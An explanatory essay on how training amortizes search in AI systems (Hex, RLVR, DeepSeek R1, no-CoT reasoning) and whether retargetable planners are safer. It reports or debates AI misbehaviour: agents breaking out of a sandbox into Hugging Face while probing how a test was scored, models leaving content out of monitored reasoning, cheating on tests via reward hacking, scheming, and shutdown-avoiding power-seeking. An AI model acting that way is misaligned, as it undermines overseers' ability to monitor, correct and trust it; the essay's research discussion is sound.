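*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search in the board game Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards of different sizes, then varied the size of the search on a 9×9 board from 1 position to 512. For a given playing strength, 10 times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much run-time compute, until the search was down to a single position.

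Jones had expected the same improvement to take much less compute at run time than in training. He attributes the result to search having to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions across every position that might arise.

How often people use a system determines which option uses less total compute. Suppose training takes 1 million units of compute and each decision then takes 1 unit. Ten times as much training would reduce the compute per decision to 1/15 of a unit.

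| Decisions made | Total compute with the original training | Total compute with 10 times the training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 million | 10.1 million |
| 9.6 million | 10.6 million | 10.6 million |
| 100 million | 101 million | 16.7 million |

Heavy use therefore favors amortization. If the exchange rate held at every scale, the run-time compute c needed for each decision would be proportional to T^−1.18, where T is training compute. For n decisions, total compute T + nc would be lowest at T = 1.18nc, with slightly more compute going to training than to all the decisions together. This reasoning doesn't apply to a theorem that somebody needs to prove only once, because there are no later uses over which to spread the training compute.

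For language models, the amount of run-time compute needed to replace a given amount of training compute varies. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on mathematics problems. On problems that a small model already sometimes solved, extra run-time compute could make it better than a model about 14 times larger for the same total compute. On the hardest problems, or when the model had many questions to answer, the larger model was the better use of compute. Search is therefore worthwhile on a rare, hard problem only if the model has some chance of proposing a solution.

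*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes a similar tradeoff at OpenAI. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, but it uses more run-time compute in total, so a company with many users has a reason to choose the larger model.

### How training turns many attempts into one

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, is a direct way to amortize a search over answers. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant method for the later training of reasoning models. It repeats a short cycle:

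1. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It updates the weights to make the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely.

The most common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores attempt i by

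Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Like AlphaZero's loop, this cycle trains a network on the results of a selection, but it selects among complete attempts instead of moves. Suppose the cycle raises a model's success rate on a kind of problem from 5% to 60%. The model then needs 4 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, down from 59. It can now run without the checker, in which case replacing the checker no longer changes the model's answers.

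The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 in this way. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) says that R1's training rewarded correct answers and the required format but did not score the intermediate reasoning. The model nevertheless learned to check its own work. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 reports that the single-attempt accuracy of an early version, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to more than 70% on a mathematics competition. Taking a majority vote among many attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%.

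R1-Zero's responses also grew from hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) to thousands. Training made repeated attempts less necessary, but each attempt took much more computation. Training stored a skill at reasoning, but the model still has to do the reasoning at run time.

### Why tree search did not work for DeepSeek

DeepSeek also tried a Monte Carlo tree search like AlphaZero's, in which the model broke an answer into parts and explored alternatives for each. The attempt failed, and DeepSeek's paper gives two reasons.

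One difficulty was the number of options. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, but a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of more than 100,000. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand at each point, but the search then tended to get stuck on answers that were only locally good.

The other problem was the value model, which scored unfinished answers. The quality of the search depended on those scores, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a model that produced accurate ones. AlphaZero's loop works because its value network improves along with its policy, and DeepSeek couldn't reproduce that improvement for text generation.

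According to the paper, tree search can still improve answers at run time if a good value model already exists. The paper covers only one company's experience with one design, but it helps explain why developers chose a simpler method. Training with a checker for finished answers requires no estimate of partial progress, which was the part DeepSeek found hardest to build.

### Does the training add abilities?

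If training only makes a model's occasional successes more reliable, it amortizes a search the original model could already have done by repeated sampling. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that this is all it does in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

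The trained models did better with one attempt. With many attempts, the base models often caught up or overtook them. An example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | First problem, 1 attempt | Second problem, 1 attempt | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99% |
| Trained model | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 1,000 samples have a 63% chance of including a success, but a training group of 16 has only a 1.6% chance. Training therefore almost never has a success to reinforce, and updates from other problems can make the rare solution even less likely. Self-play had a similar limitation in the Chessformer experiment, where it corrected none of the mistakes in which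 the right move had started with a probability below 5%.

The paper's remedy trains normally on problems with enough correct attempts and keeps the model close to its original behavior on the risky ones, which have too few. In a study of 3,000 problems, this method preserved rare correct solutions that ordinary GRPO lost.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical version of the argument. It treats a model as a set of solution strategies with probabilities, which training changes. Once the strategies specialize in different problems, every update that raises average single-attempt success must lower success on at least one problem. But these updates only multiply the strategies' existing probabilities, so a strategy that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. The theorem therefore covers only the redistribution of existing skill and can't rule out that real training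 creates new skill.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that the standard method cannot learn from problems with no correct attempts. It argues that a curriculum, or planned sequence of training problems, can supply the missing training signal and take a model beyond what its base model can do. It tests whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model fails, when both are given the same large number of attempts.

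Pass@k can also overstate a base model's ability. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. The comparison is more convincing for proofs or computer programs, where luck helps much less.

The evidence best supports a limited form of Yue and colleagues' claim. Standard RLVR mostly makes existing successes more reliable when few or none of the model's initial attempts at the harder problems are correct. Other kinds of training can do more. Losing rare strategies matters for retargeting even if average skill rises, because fewer strategies remain for a new verifier to select.

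### Copying reasoning into smaller models

Developers can also amortize by training a small model on the written reasoning of a large one. DeepSeek used R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces, and fine-tuned smaller models on them. A fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the same mathematics competition. A base model of that size scored 47.0% after DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly.

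Yue and colleagues found that this kind of distillation, unlike standard RLVR, could expand the range of problems a model solved. The large model supplies successful solutions that the small one would almost never have written, so the small model can learn from them without having to find them itself.

Distilling Stockfish into a chess network removed the explicit search, but distilling reasoning traces into a small model keeps the intermediate steps. The small model learns to write those steps itself, so distillation shrinks the network, but the model still uses run-time compute to reason.

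### Solving harder problems without written reasoning

Models have also become better at answering without writing any steps. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this by how long people take to do tasks that a model solves 50% of the time. The figure for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019, reaching about three minutes with GPT-5.5.

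OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), went well beyond that. Without written steps, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the changes they tracked came faster than they had expected.

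*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* puts the horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, using Redwood Research's method on a wider mix of tasks. This range depends on the questionable assumption that Astra would fail all 10 imaginary tests with longer tasks, which the researchers added because it had nearly perfect scores on 10 of the 37 real tests. Without the imaginary tests, the estimate for tasks with short answers was 2.5 hours, with enormous uncertainty. A commenter objected that Astra might well solve some of the longer tasks.

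The scores on individual tests are more informative:

| Test, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Sudoku and KenKen often require a player to try a number, follow its consequences and go back. Astra remained weak at both, as you would expect if a single pass is poorly suited to long searches. But the chess result shows that a single pass can replace a lot of search when the patterns are familiar enough.

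These scores can't establish that Astra simply recalls stored answers. In another test, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to each prompt raised Astra's score on the mathematics problems by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the network more positions at which to compute. At least part of Astra's skill therefore seems to come from unwritten computation at run time, which could be a search or ordinary calculation.

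*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) links better unwritten reasoning to some changes in network design and to lower perplexity (more accurate text prediction) in the base model. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the connection with perplexity. Better prediction usually comes from larger networks and more training, so the correlation doesn't isolate a cause. But it suggests that unwritten reasoning develops through general training on text, not only through the cycle that rewards correct answers.

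A change in network design may have contributed too. Hashim describes a news report that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its layers more than once before producing each token, so it can take more steps in sequence. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) says OpenAI disputed the report. The company said Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that this was unintentional. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra would still have to write down most long chains of dependent steps.

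Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable measure of how much a model searches. AISI found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can strengthen this control. A short trace may therefore omit options the model considered.

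### Longer runs, agent teams and world models

Developers increasingly use models as agents on long tasks, as Taylor and colleagues note. These tasks take a lot of run-time compute, which seems to point toward search, but an agent can work for hours without searching. If it takes one action, reads the result and then takes the next, it is using an amortized policy many times in a row.

The same distinction applies to teams of agents. Ten agents are dividing up the work if each writes one part of a program, but they are searching if each writes the whole program and tests select the best version. AlphaEvolve works in a similar way to the searching team, and its results show that this kind of search is worthwhile when solving the problem is valuable and a program can score the answers.

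Investment in world models is weaker evidence for run-time search than it may appear. Meta's V-JEPA 2 robot uses its world model to plan each action, but Dreamer 4 uses one only to train a policy. A better world model helps both designs, and because planning is slow, developers have a reason to prefer Dreamer's.

Developers can also use search to train amortized policies. When agents find a solution that passes its tests, a developer can add it to the next model's training data. If similar problems come up often, that model may solve them on the first attempt, and the developer can reserve compute-intensive search for problems it still fails.

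## Does retargetability make AI systems safer?

Planners with replaceable objectives seem safer than the amortized policies that frontier training favors, because developers can correct a system's goal only if they can change it. Several researchers disagree. Some think a system whose skill can serve any goal will easily end up serving the wrong one. Others think a policy tied to its training data is less likely to do something extreme.

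### Skill that serves any goal

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, argues that a mind's capabilities are mostly separate from its goals. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he compares capability to a well that many kinds of training slide into. Accurate reasoning and useful planning help with almost every task, so training on very different tasks develops the same skills. But he says the objective is a "free parameter", and no similar force pulls it toward what the developers want.

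Soares imagines a company that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to follow goals in plain English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions well. Then one system becomes able to master fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering, a change Soares calls a "sharp left turn". The training that made its beliefs more accurate still works because accuracy helps with any goal, but the training to accept shutdown fails because shutdown gets in the way of almost any goal.

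The main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, but when people became clever enough to understand this, they invented condoms rather than adopting gene transmission as their goal.

One commenter asked why a system would become good at pursuing goals, including by avoiding shutdown, before or around the time it became a superhuman scientist. Even if the two skills share a deep structure, they may develop at very different speeds. By analogy, matter and energy are equivalent, but the industrial revolution gave people huge amounts of energy without letting them create matter in bulk.

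Another commenter thought evolution was a poor analogy for a planner, because evolution selected behavior directly, while a planner has a separate world model, reward function and plan. The commenter expected this separation to help alignment carry over to new situations, but not nearly enough, because human preferences are complicated and the data about them may contain systematic errors. The results for PLDM, the planner that learns its world model without rewards, fit the expectation that separation helps, since its written cost function stayed the same when the maze changed.

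*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes a later version of the case, by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, for relying on the evolution analogy instead of evidence and for making no testable predictions. Soares anticipated part of this complaint in the 2022 post. He admits there that most of the early warning evidence he expects has already appeared, so people who still doubt the argument may go on doubting it until it is too late.

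In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares the argument with the opposite claim, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. He traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy or supervision the AI will have, and ends up mostly pessimistic.

Many trained networks are less modular than Soares's argument requires. The Hex networks lost every game when only the goal changed, so their skill could not be redirected to just any goal. PLDM's world model, and language models that follow written instructions, come closer to the kind of skill Soares describes.

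### Staying close to the training data

Beren Millidge expects amortized systems to be safer than planners. Extra compute helps a network match its training data more closely, which makes it less likely to produce a dangerous solution if the data contain almost none. The main remaining risk is that the network generalizes wrongly. A planner with a flawed objective becomes more dangerous with extra compute, because a longer search can reach harmful options that nobody anticipated.

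Millidge also expects fewer sudden jumps in ability from amortized systems. A chess search program needs only the rules and a lot of compute, while an amortized player has to learn from millions of games and improves gradually as it gets more of them. Developers can shape a pure planner only through its reward function, but they can also shape an amortized system through its data, which might let them give it a fuzzy notion of human values.

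The usefulness of an amortized system is limited for the same reason. Suppose someone asks a language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to align AI. The training data contain no such book, so a model that has learned its data well will write what people today would guess the book says.

Millidge thinks advanced AI will probably be a mostly amortized hybrid, because amortization saves so much computation and people seem to work this way. Millidge considers this forecast highly uncertain, but so far it fits reasoning models well.

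Commenters were less convinced that such systems would be safe. One pointed out that a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data by exploring, and that it explores more widely with more compute. If a harmful solution earns a reward, the policy learns it. Developers would then have to remove such solutions from the data, which might be as hard as removing them from a planner's search.

This objection applies directly to reasoning models, which learn from their own successful attempts. If a checker accepts a program that cheats on its tests, training makes cheating more likely, and the trained model can then cheat on its first attempt without searching.

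A second commenter doubted that developers could predict how a network behaves in unfamiliar situations. Measurements on familiar data show how performance improves with scale, but nobody can list all the unfamiliar situations a system might encounter.

Others pointed out that people can build a search around an amortized model. One described a system in which a network proposes a few general plans and predicts their results, and a separate process picks the plan that best serves a goal. World Action Planner and AlphaEvolve now work roughly this way. Each proposal may stay close to the network's training data, but a search that keeps building on the best proposals can move far beyond that data, as AlphaEvolve's new method of matrix multiplication shows.

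Millidge was also somewhat reassured by the limited depth of a single forward pass, but warned that a search could form across several passes if a model used its own output to store information. Reasoning models now routinely store information this way.

### An objective that people can read

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, wants to build planners partly because he thinks they will be easier to control. His stated aims include systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" (LeCun, 2024). Fine-tuning changes behavior indirectly, through the weights, whereas an engineer can read a planner's objective and correct it.

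LeCun described the design in *World Models: Enabling the next AI revolution*, a lecture at Brown University in April 2026. Like PLDM, the system searches for the actions whose predicted results have the lowest cost, but the cost has two parts. A task cost scores the final state, and guardrail costs score the predicted states for safety.

If the costs are simply added together, the planner chooses

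a* = argmin_a [ C(ŝ_T) + Σₜ G(ŝₜ) ]

where ŝₜ is the predicted state after t steps, C is the task cost and G is the guardrail cost. For long tasks, LeCun proposes several levels of planning. To travel from his office in New York to Paris, the top level might set the subgoal of reaching the airport, and a lower level would work out how to get a taxi. Each level has its own guardrails.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is trying to build such systems and lists "controllable and safe" among its aims. IBM reports that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. The full design is still a long-term vision, in the words of LeCun's lecture. The lecture includes robot planning with V-JEPA 2 among its results, but that planner had only a task objective, so the experiment didn't test guardrails.

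An objective that people can read may still be wrong, and a search will find its errors. Suppose a robot's route past a person adds 5 to the guardrail cost but takes 8 off the task cost, compared with a safer route. A planner that minimizes the sum of the two costs will take the risky route. A strict limit on guardrail costs would prevent this, but only when the world model predicts the danger. LeCun wants world models to ignore irrelevant details, but if a model leaves out a vase, for example, a guardrail can't protect it.

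A learned guardrail can also be over-optimized, meaning that a longer search finds more of the scorer's errors. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope give the example of a hospital whose language model suggests N plans for an operation. A classifier estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. As N grows, the system finds plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating.

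Belrose and Pope find this example partly reassuring because the plan is useless rather than a clever plot to avoid lawsuits. There is no particular reason to expect a classifier trained on past medical plans to give its highest score to blackmailing the hospital's managers. The example is less reassuring when the scorer is an accurate program, because then a plan that scores well usually does what the objective describes.

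LeCun thinks engineering can handle the risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In an interview, LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments that should have contained the agents, and said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In October 2026, the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported that LeCun had said in Seoul that better architecture and safety engineering could control such risks.

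The evaluation group METR investigated the break-in in August 2026 and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, which is hard to describe as exactly what OpenAI asked for. But if LeCun is right about the agents, the incident is also a warning about his own design, because it would show a system causing harm by faithfully pursuing an incomplete objective.

### Redirection by other people

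If developers can replace a system's objective, a thief or a malicious customer might be able to do so too. Reversing PLDM's goal took little more than a minus sign, and nothing in its design distinguishes a legitimate new goal from a harmful one. Whoever controlled the cost function of a much more capable planner of this kind could use its full capabilities for their own ends.

Alexander Turner, who proved the theorem about retargetability and power-seeking with Prasad Tadepalli, worries more about such misuse than about AI systems that develop harmful goals by themselves. Turner's concerns include people who turn models into agents and assign them large projects, misuse by governments, and the concentration of power among the owners of opaque AI systems.

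Developers can limit the danger by controlling access. For example, they could run a planner on their own computers and let customers change the task but not the guardrails. This protection disappears if someone obtains the weights and the planning code.

Storing the goal in a network's weights is also a weak safeguard. The Hex network learned to win at Misère Hex after 20 more hours of training, so a thief with enough compute could likewise retrain a stolen policy for a new goal. A policy that resisted retraining would also be harder for its developers to correct.

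### Why most goals favor staying active

Turner and Tadepalli identify another danger, which doesn't require a malicious user. If a system can pursue many outcomes and only one of them is shutting down, most of the goals it could have will favor staying active.

Suppose a robot can shut down, make coffee or clean. Its utility function gives these outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and it chooses the one with the highest value. There are six possible orders:

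| Shut down | Make coffee | Clean | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | make coffee |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | make coffee |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | clean |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | clean |

The robot stays active in four of the six cases. With nine active outcomes and one shutdown outcome, it would stay active in 90% of cases.

The theorem generalizes this count to any system that meets the stronger definition of retargetability, in which n different shuffles move the choice from A (such as shutting down) to B (such as staying active). For such a system, at least n times as many shuffled versions of any setting favor B as favor A.

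The proof matches each setting that favors A with n settings that favor B, with no overlap between matches. In the table, each of the two shutdown rows becomes one active row when the value of shutting down is swapped with the value of coffee, and another when it is swapped with the value of cleaning. These swaps produce all four active rows.

The result also covers an imperfect planner that samples a few plans at random and picks the best. Turner and Tadepalli apply the result to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple. Far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so a planner that maximizes the value of the final screen leaves the room under most reward functions. DQN, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, isn't good enough at exploring to leave the room under any reward, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Turner and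 Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power by keeping their options open.

"Most" here means most of the shuffled versions of a given setting, each counted once. It is not the probability that a developer will choose a setting or that training will produce it. A developer who wants the robot to shut down can use either of the first two rows, regardless of the other four. The count would be a forecast only if all six rows were equally likely, which the theorem neither assumes nor proves. Turner and Tadepalli state that their results don't prove people will build AI systems with dangerous goals.

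The prediction also depends on whether the shuffled values belong to final outcomes or to actions. Suppose a player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible actions and will die unless it climbs down. If the values belong to final outcomes, the player climbs down under most settings, because survival makes more outcomes possible. If they belong to actions, the player takes one of the other four actions under most settings and dies. To use the theorem, a researcher has to know which kind of value a real system acts on.

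Turner has since become more critical of this line of work. In training, the reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network, so the trained network may not seek reward. Turner says an earlier paper on optimal policies was badly mistaken in assuming that it would, and the paper with Tadepalli less so. For this reason, Turner regrets spending thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems, but still considers the results informative about agents that choose actions to bring about particular outcomes.

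### Do networks have a slot for a goal?

Belrose and Pope criticize a related counting argument about scheming, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out in his report *Scheming AIs*. A scheming AI pretends to share its developers' goals until it can pursue its own. The argument is that many goals could lead an AI to scheme and still earn a high reward in training, while only a few specific goals would make it earn that reward honestly. Without a reason to expect otherwise, training therefore seems more likely to produce a schemer.

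Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. They give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers is wrong on nearly all the other problems, but the network still learned to add. Training evidently doesn't produce a random function from among those that fit the data.

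Belrose and Pope also reject the picture of a mind with a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever goal is in the slot. They quote Millidge, who argues that such flexibility is inefficient because the system has to keep information that is useless for its current goal and give up shortcuts that work only for that goal. Belrose and Pope think a network instead learns many habits suited to different situations, and that its "goal" is a convenient description of those habits. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

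Experiments with MuZero support the point about efficiency, since much of its skill depended on parts trained for a single reward. But this is an argument only against goal slots that arise in training. Engineers can also build goal slots, such as PLDM's cost function and AlphaEvolve's scoring function.

Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the idea of mesa-optimizers, replied that Belrose and Pope should count the programs that could implement each function, rather than the functions themselves. A simple rule can be part of a huge number of programs, because the rest of each program can be arbitrary filler. Counting programs correctly predicts that networks will generalize, and Hubinger thinks it still gives reason to worry about deception. Turner answered that nobody understands real networks well enough to do this count.

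In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Byrnes argued that good behavior in training can't rule out scheming, because an AI that understood its situation could have almost any goal and still give the right answers to help it reach that goal later. Byrnes accepted that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if there are other reasons to think this kind of scheming isn't a realistic possibility.

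Carlsmith defended the idea that goals can be real causes of behavior. People buy a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there, and an AI that reasons about its goals in the same way would have goals in more than a loose sense. It could have such goals even if they weren't stored in a separate component that an engineer could find and edit. Wentworth's proposal to retarget a network's search does require such a component.

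*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) states that all these arguments apply only when there is no strong reason to expect one of the rarer outcomes. Training is meant to provide such a reason, so the disagreement is about which goals training favors, and counting the possible goals can't settle that.

### Redirectable, misdirected and competent

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that a system can be competent at the wrong goal without being easy to redirect. They trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. As a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay recounts, the agent learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. Putting the coin in a random place in about 2% of the training episodes fixed the problem.

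This agent has no input for a new goal, so its developers can't redirect it at run time. Training misdirected it because the coin and the end of the level were always in the same place. It could still get through the level, so it remained competent after the misdirection. Other systems combine these properties differently:

| System | Can developers redirect it easily? | How could it get the wrong goal? | Would it pursue that goal competently? |
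|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-collecting agent | only by retraining, which was cheap | two possible goals always coincided in training | yes, in familiar kinds of levels |
| PLDM | yes, with a new cost function | a person writes the wrong cost function | yes, if its model predicts what the goal depends on |
| Language model | often, with a written instruction | a preference from training competes with the instruction | often, since its skills serve many goals |

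The coin experiment complicates Millidge's case for amortized systems, because a policy can stay close to its training data and still have learned the wrong goal from it. The experiment also only partly supports Soares. The agent remained skilled while failing to pursue the intended goal, but slightly more varied training data corrected this, and the agent had no understanding of its training that could have led it to hide the problem.

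More general skill makes a system easier to redirect and also more capable of harm if its goal is wrong. How likely the goal is to be wrong depends on the training data, the reward and the people who write the objective, not on the system's general skill.
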